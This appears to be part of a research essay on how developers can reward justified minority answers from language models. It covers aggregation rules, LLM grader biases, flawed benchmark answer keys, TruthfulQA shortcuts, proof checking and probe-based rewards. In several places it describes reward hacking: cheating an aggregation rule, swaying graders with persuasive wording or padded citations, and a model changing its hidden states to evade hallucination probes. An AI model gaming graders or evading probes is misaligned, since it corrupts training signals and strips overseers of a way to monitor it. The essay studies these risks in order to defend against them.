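"No" is more common than predicted, so the rule selects it. A majority vote would choose "yes," and so would averaging everyone's probabilities, which gives 61%. The rule works because every prediction lies between 60% and 90%, the two shares of "yes" answers that people consider possible. "Yes" will therefore be more common than the average prediction if Sydney is the capital and less common if it isn't.

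The rule also picks the majority answer when that answer is more popular than predicted. If 90% had said yes, the average prediction would have been 82%, and "yes" would have won. In the original experiments, on subjects such as state capitals and skin lesions, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

However, the rule makes demanding assumptions. People must answer honestly and share a roughly correct picture of how answers depend on the truth. The crowd must be large enough for the actual shares to be meaningful. With three models, an answer's share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A developer can sample one model hundreds of times, but this mostly measures the model's own randomness. If none of the samples contains the true answer, the rule can't find it. If a model is rewarded when its answer wins, it could cheat by predicting that few others will give that answer.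 A proper scoring rule for the predictions would discourage this.

None of the group experiments above asked models to predict each other's answers, so they don't test the rule. He, Qiao and colleagues cite a related approach by Rui Ai and colleagues from 2025, which weights answers using information about how models tend to agree. A direct test could use questions with popular wrong answers, a varied set of models, and a separate prediction from each model of the others' answers. Language models might be good at such predictions because their training data includes much about common misconceptions, but they would have to predict other models' answers rather than people's.

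### Showing a dissenting answer to people

A developer can show the user both the majority's answer and the dissenter's instead of choosing between them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this in an online experiment with 348 participants. Participants predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. They then saw the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers and answered again. The advisers were decision trees that were each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

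With three advisers, people resisted a wrong majority more often if one adviser dissented. But they also followed a right majority less often:

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority (unanimous / one dissenter) | Switched to a right majority's answer (unanimous / one dissenter) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

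Whether the dissenter helps therefore depends on *q*, the share of cases in which the majority is right when a person disagrees with it. If a dissenter makes people keep right answers more often by *g*, and accept right advice less often by *l*, accuracy rises when *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*), by the same arithmetic as in Lee's rule for challenging a model. This rough calculation puts the threshold at 47% in the income task, 59% in the reoffending task and 60% in the dating task. When *q* is above the threshold, the dissenter has too much influence and lowers accuracy.

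The calculation is rough because Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign dissent at random. It occurred when the decision trees disagreed, presumably on harder cases. People's accuracy still improved in all three tasks after they saw a two-to-one split, and it also improved after a four-to-one split among five advisers. It didn't improve significantly after a three-to-two split, which some participants may have found confusing.

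Because the dissent was genuine, people could use it to judge how reliable the majority was. If a developer instead had one model object to every answer, it would object equally often whether the majority was right or wrong. Its objections would then give people no reason to trust the majority less, but they might do so anyway.

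## How can a grader tell a justified minority position from an invented one?

A grader can reliably tell a justified minority position from an invented one only if it can check the position without relying on how convincing the argument sounds, for example by running a program, verifying a proof or waiting for the outcome. Graders that only read the argument still make too many mistakes. Most widely held beliefs about matters of fact are true, so if a model disputes them indiscriminately, even a grader that rejects nine in ten baseless objections will approve more baseless ones than justified ones.

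### Why a 10% error rate is too high

Suppose a model disputes 1,000 widely held claims, 20 of which are false. For simplicity, its objections to the 20 false claims count as justified and the other 980 as unjustified. A grader that passes 90% of the justified objections and 10% of the unjustified ones passes 18 justified objections and 98 unjustified ones, so only about 16% of those it rewards are justified.

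In general, if a share *π* of the claims is false, and the grader passes justified dissents at a rate *s* and unjustified ones at a rate *f*, the justified share of what it rewards is

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

To raise this share to 90% while still passing 18 good dissents, the grader may pass only 2 of the 980 bad ones, or about 0.2%. Passing more of the good ones hardly helps, and a grader can afford to miss many of them if it is strict enough:

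| Justified dissents passed | Unjustified dissents passed | Good / bad dissents rewarded | Justified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18 / 98 | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 20 / 98 | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 18 / 10 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 10 / 1 | 91% |

A more selective model also raises the share of passed dissents that are justified. If it disputes only 40 claims, 16 of them false, the grader in the first row passes about 14 justified dissents and about 2 unjustified ones, so that share is 86%.

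Training with the grader in the first row can still work if rejected dissents lose points. Suppose a dissent earns 1 point if it passes and loses 1 if it fails, while silence earns 0. A justified dissent then earns 0.8 points on average, and a baseless one loses 0.8. A model that can tell the two apart will learn to dissent selectively, since disputing everything would lose about 0.77 points per claim.

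However, the 10% is an average. If the grader passes some recognizable kind of baseless dissent, such as dissent with many references, more than half the time, that kind earns points on average, and training will make it more common. A developer therefore needs to know which kinds of baseless dissent the grader passes, as well as how often it passes baseless dissent overall.

### When the answer key is wrong

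A grader that relies only on an answer key won't be swayed by style, but it will mark correct answers wrong when they contradict errors in the key. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit lab that builds AI tools for research, published an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, plus or minus 3.7 points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. The auditors objected that people have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that it may be too reactive to count as noble.

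The exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answers fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam also accepted only questions whose submitted answers leading models failed to match, which probably raised the error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answers, and models match 80% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The filter keeps 190 questions with right answers and all 50 with wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

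Developers can use the same arithmetic to find errors in an answer key, because the key is more likely to be wrong on questions where good models disagree with it.

After the audit, FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that people and AI tools had checked. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, had experts review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. So the error rate depends partly on how many experts have to object, and some questions may have no settled answer for the answer key.

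Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, approving 668 questions as written, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The revisions also addressed ambiguous wording and faulty explanations, so these numbers don't mean that most of the answers were wrong. Eight leading models scored 7–10 points higher on the new version, and 30–40 points higher on items whose original question or answer contained an error. Many of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore correct answers that disagreed with the key, or reasonable answers to flawed questions.

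Zhai and colleagues also found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the questions or answers, so confidence could help a developer choose which questions to recheck. Their reviewers saw several models' attempts at each question, which may have biased some answers toward mistakes the models share. But experts made the final decisions, and sending a disputed answer to experts is much better than automatically penalizing the model that disputed it.

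### Graders that respond to references and tone

A grading model can assess arguments that no answer key covers, but other content in the text can influence its judgment. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked five models to pick the right answer from ten options, then added a statement that lent false authority to a wrong one. Average accuracy fell from 55% to 39% in chemistry and from 68% to 51% in history. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was more accurate, but its accuracy in chemistry still fell from 91% to 78%. Small differences in this study mean little, because one model's accuracy in mathematics without any added statement was 37% in one experiment and 57% in another. The drops in chemistry and history are more credible because they occurred in nearly every model.

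Adding a citation doesn't always raise a grader's score much. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to score answers from 1 to 10, then changed the presentation without changing the content. A plausible academic citation raised the scores given by Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more easily influenced models, by about 0.02 points on average, while a note that the answer had been "carefully revised" raised them by about 0.8.

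The largest effect came from a note that most earlier reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, which lowered Llama's scores by 1.6 points. A note that most had found it helpful didn't raise them. A grader like this would give the same answer a lower score for being unpopular, which would put minority positions at a disadvantage. GPT-4.1 was much less sensitive to negative notes in general.

Citations can also make a model more likely to reject a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) combined true and false claims with real and made-up citations in about 220,000 prompts. Adding a made-up citation to a true claim raised the seven models' error rates by 3 to 22 points. Adding one to a false claim slightly increased errors in three models but reduced them in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini. Made-up citations therefore seem to have encouraged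 Llama, Haiku and GPT to disagree whether the claim was true or false.

This suspicion was sometimes reasonable, since half the citations came from a different field than the claim. But real citations also raised error rates on true claims in six of the seven models. A grader that reacted this way would reject well-supported dissents along with invented ones. The models in this experiment responded to claims rather than grading answers, so the size of the effect on grading is uncertain.

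Persuasive wording and labels can also sway model graders. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive phrases to wrong solutions to math problems, and model graders raised their scores by up to 8% on average. Warning the graders about such phrases did not remove the effect. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and favored those attributed to a language model least. Both models also preferred answers labeled as new to those labeled as old.

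These effects are small or moderate when nobody is trying to exploit them, but training reinforces whatever raises the score. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a reward that encouraged citations increased the number of citation-like strings in a legal model's answers about tenfold.

A grader that looks up references avoids some of these problems but can mistake real sources for fake ones. Naboulsi used such a grader to count fake citations, but its web searches became less reliable during the study, and it marked some real works as made up because it couldn't find them. This error may especially affect minority positions, because they often rest on obscure sources. A grader should therefore distinguish sources it couldn't find from sources that don't exist, and a developer should regularly test it on real but obscure works.

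### Passing a misconception test without the questions

A test of popular misconceptions can fail to measure justified dissent. If the false answers all look alike, a model can pass by picking whichever answer looks different. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed this for the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the set of misconception questions that several experiments in earlier sections used.

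In one question about the real meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", three of the four options are about marijuana or drugs, and the fourth is about the loss of innocence in children. Only one option can be right, so the two that mention smoking weed and smoking marijuana must both be wrong, because they mean the same thing. The correct answer is the loss of innocence, which is also the odd one out.

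By this reasoning, a program that ruled out options implying other options, then looked for the odd one out, could in theory get 79.6% of 256 questions right. In practice, a version that used Gemini to apply the two rules got about 67% right without seeing the questions. Random guessing would get 22%, and GPT-4 got 60% when it came out.

The odd-one-out rule is a crude form of contrarianism, because it rejects whatever most of the options say. Favoring denials can also pick out true answers. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. If a model were given equal numbers of true and false answers and accepted only those that began with a negation, about 80% of the answers it accepted would be true. A developer who rewarded performance on such a test could unintentionally train a model to favor denials.

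*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* addresses these shortcuts with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and format. It reports that the TruthfulQA team's tests in 2021 and 2022 suggested models weren't exploiting the shortcuts much, though newer models might. The free-response version also avoids most of these problems, because the model writes its own answer. But a person or a model then grades that answer, which brings back the biases described above.

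### Proofs and programs

The alternatives to reading an argument and judging it differ mainly in what they require:

| Check | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or execution | A precise statement that a program can check | Covers few questions outside mathematics and software |
| Replication or a later result | Money and time | The answer may come too late for training |
| Historical reversals | A model that doesn't know what happened next | The outcome may be in its training data |
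| Matched pairs | Claims whose truth is known | Best suited to errors that experts already recognize |
| Signals inside the model | Access to the model and examples labeled true or false | The signal can share the labels' mistakes |

Mathematics offers the clearest case of a justified dissent that graders could check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so two different inputs can never give the same output. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the help of the AI model Claude Fable. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three numbers:

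*F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer can confirm almost instantly. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map isn't reversible. Anyone can check this with fractions. For the second input, 1 + *xy* is −1/2, so the two terms of *F*₁ are −13/16 and 9/16, which add up to −1/4.

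In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification." He also thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it, because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel. A grader can therefore check a dissenting claim like this one without being able to find the counterexample or having to trust whoever did.

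In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the result in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Checks in Lean, another such program, appeared on the day of the announcement.

The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a day or two after a counterexample was announced, what mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that the question's premise was wrong because nobody had found a counterexample. It offered to look at a source, which is a sensible response to a surprising claim, but a grader that relied on its memory and didn't check the source would have marked a correct dissent as wrong.

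A proof checker passes practically no false claims, so it easily meets the 0.2% limit, but it still has to check the right statement. The counterexample refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is open, so a model that declared the conjecture false in every dimension would be claiming too much. A proof checker also gives no credit for good reasons that fall short of a proof, so a mathematician who had only such reasons to doubt the conjecture in 2025 would have had nothing to submit.

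Running a program is similarly decisive if the dissent is about what the program does, as long as the tests are right.

### Claims that only observation can settle

For claims about the world, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the experiment. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Before a study is repeated, a developer could ask a model how likely the finding is to fail, then reward its answer with a proper scoring rule once the result is known.

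In fields like this, the base rate helps the grader. Suppose a model disputes 100 findings, 64 of which would fail if repeated, and the grader again passes 90% of the justified objections and 10% of the rest. It passes about 58 justified objections and 4 unjustified ones, so 94% of the objections it rewards are justified, compared with 16% for the popular claims. This calculation treats every failed repeat as a refutation, but a repeat can miss a real effect by chance. Developers could also choose experiments that are about to report results, which shortens the wait and avoids the cost of running new ones.

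In historical reversals, the grader already knows which side was right. In the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was an important cause. They were right, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005. A grader could give a model the evidence available in 1984 and ask it who had the better case.

However, any current model's training data includes text about the Nobel Prize, so an answer that favors Marshall and Warren may just reproduce the known outcome. Changing their names and the bacterium's might not help much, because the story is so well known. A better test would use a model trained only on text from before the reversal, or reversals that happened after a model's training ended. Old text collections can still contain later introductions or misdated documents, and recent reversals are few.

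A test of only successful challenges would also reward a model for always siding with the challenger, so a test should include failed ones, such as cold fusion. In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but most other laboratories that tried to reproduce the result couldn't.

### Matched pairs

A developer can test for this kind of indiscriminate skepticism more directly with pairs of popular claims, one false and one true, that are similar in topic and popularity. For example, "sugar makes children hyperactive" could be paired with "lead exposure harms children's development." The developer writes a dissent from each claim with the same structure, tone, length and number of references, and gives both to the grader. A grader that responds only to style will give them the same score, so the difference between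 the scores measures how much it responds to the evidence.

The same design can test the model instead of the grader. The developer asks the model about both claims and scores it by how often it disputes the false one minus how often it disputes the true one. A model that disputes everything or disputes nothing scores zero. Buchan's dual-stance test is related, but it pairs opposite positions on the same topic.

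A simple pair doesn't show whether the grader noticed invented evidence. Khurana and colleagues varied the truth of the claim and the reality of the citation separately, and a test of dissent could do something similar:

| The dissent is from | With real, strong evidence | With real but selective evidence | With invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false popular claim | Pass | Partial credit, if the dissent is cautious | Fail |
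| A true popular claim | Rarely possible | Fail | Fail |

A grader that passes the top-right case is rewarding a correct conclusion with no grounds, like the invented Danish trial about sugar.

Choosing between graders by the difference in scores can still be misleading. A grader that passes 90% of justified dissents and 10% of unjustified ones has a difference of 80 points. One that passes 50% and 0.1% has a difference of only about 50 points, yet in the opening example 91% of the dissents it rewards are justified, compared with 16% for the first grader. Developers should therefore report both rates, and they need a large test to measure the second. Even if a grader makes no mistakes on the test, it takes about 1,500 unjustified dissents to show with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than 0.2% of them. A test with 100 pairs is too small to show that a grader is good, though it can detect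 a bad one.

Matched pairs also need protection against the shortcuts in TruthfulQA. One precaution is to give a program the answers without the claims and check whether it can still pick the right ones. *Judging by the cover* describes a procedure that scores each pair of answers by how much their surface features reveal which is right. A harder problem is that the developer has to know which popular claim is false to build a pair, so the test covers only errors that experts have already recognized. A grader could do very well by always agreeing with the experts.

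### Finding errors in published papers

Some published papers contain errors that their authors and reviewers missed, so they can be used to test dissent from experts. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found about 21% of the errors, and only about 6% of its reports matched a known error.

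Some of the other reports may have described real errors that nobody had recorded, so 6% probably underestimates how often o3 was right. Newer models should also do better. But all the papers in SPOT contained an error, so the test can't measure how often a model flags a sound paper. That rate matters a great deal if most papers have no serious error. If 5% of papers contained errors and a model flagged 80% of those papers and 20% of the sound ones, only 17% of the papers it flagged would contain an error.

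Models can also accept papers too readily. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write AI research papers with made-up results, without running any experiments. Three other OpenAI models reviewed them, with an acceptance threshold based on 200 real conference submissions. Up to 82% of the fake papers passed, depending on how GPT-5 had presented them. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. When told to look for fabrication, they detected it barely better than chance.

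These reviewers could only read the papers, and a careful forgery can be entirely consistent. A grader would have a better chance of catching one if it could ask for the data and rerun the analysis. The mismatch between the reviewers' comments and their scores is easier to fix, because a developer can withhold the reward whenever a serious concern is unresolved, whatever the overall score.

A better test of error-finding could pair a paper's original version with its corrected one. The model should report the error in the original but not in the corrected version, even though the two texts are almost the same. If the correction appeared after the model's training ended, the model couldn't remember it. The corrected version may contain other errors, so the test should score only whether the model reports the one the authors fixed.

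### Rewards from inside the model

All of these checks examine what a model writes. A grader can also use signs inside the model that it is making something up. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, tried this on Gemma-3-12B in *Features as Rewards*. It trained small classifiers called probes on the model's hidden states, using labels that Gemini 2.5 produced with access to web search.

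The method has four steps:

1. A probe finds specific factual claims in the model's answer.
2. Another probe estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
3. When it flags one, the model writes several possible corrections or retractions.
4. Two more probes grade these, and their scores become the reward in reinforcement learning.

Probes are cheap to run. Goodfire spent roughly $2,500 to train the model for about 360 steps with probes as the grader, and estimates that the same money would have paid for only 3 to 5 steps with Gemini and web search.

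On 999 test prompts, hallucinations fell by 58% when the model corrected itself while writing and the probes chose the best of 32 possible corrections each time. Without these corrections, the reduction was 31%, so much of the benefit came from using the probes and corrections while the model was writing. Goodfire attributes about 35 of the 58 points to the effect of corrections on what the model wrote next, 12.5 to fixing the flagged claims, and 10 to the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Even without the training, corrections during writing made later claims about 25% less likely to be hallucinations.

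The model could learn to change its hidden states so that the probes no longer detect its false claims, and the developer would then lose a useful way of monitoring it. To prevent this, Goodfire ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read text written by the model in training. The model in training therefore could not evade the probes by changing its own hidden states.

Goodfire reports that the probes still worked on the model after training, which is encouraging. But the model can still learn to write false claims that the frozen copy doesn't recognize as false, and longer training would give it more opportunity to do so. Goodfire's results come from one model and one fairly short training run. A developer could keep some probes out of training and use them only to check whether the others still work.

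When a model dissents, probes seem most promising for checking the details it gives. A model that invents a Danish trial may show internal signs that it isn't recalling anything, even if its conclusion about sugar is right. Probes are less suited to judging the conclusion. If the frozen copy has absorbed a popular misconception, or if Gemini accepted that misconception when it labeled the training examples, a probe might flag the correct minority view as a hallucination. Goodfire's experiment can't show how often this happens, because it divides test prompts by subject, such as medicine and history, rather than by whether the popular answer is false.

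### Combining imperfect checks

A developer can require a dissent to pass several different checks. If each passes 90% of justified dissents and 10% of unjustified ones, and their errors are independent, the results for the original 1,000 claims improve quickly:

| Checks a dissent must pass | Good / bad dissents rewarded | Justified share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 / 98 | 16% |
| Two | 16 / 10 | 62% |
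| Three | 15 / 1 | 94% |

Three mediocre checks could therefore work as well as one excellent one. But if 2% of the baseless dissents pass all three, about 20 will get through, and the share of passing dissents that are justified falls to roughly 42%. Three language models that read the same argument are likely to make the same mistakes. A source lookup, a probe and a rerun of the analysis have less in common, so their errors should overlap less. A developer can measure the overlap by giving all the checks the same baseless dissents and counting how many pass every one. The developer should repeat this during training, because the model will learn to produce the kinds of baseless dissent that pass.
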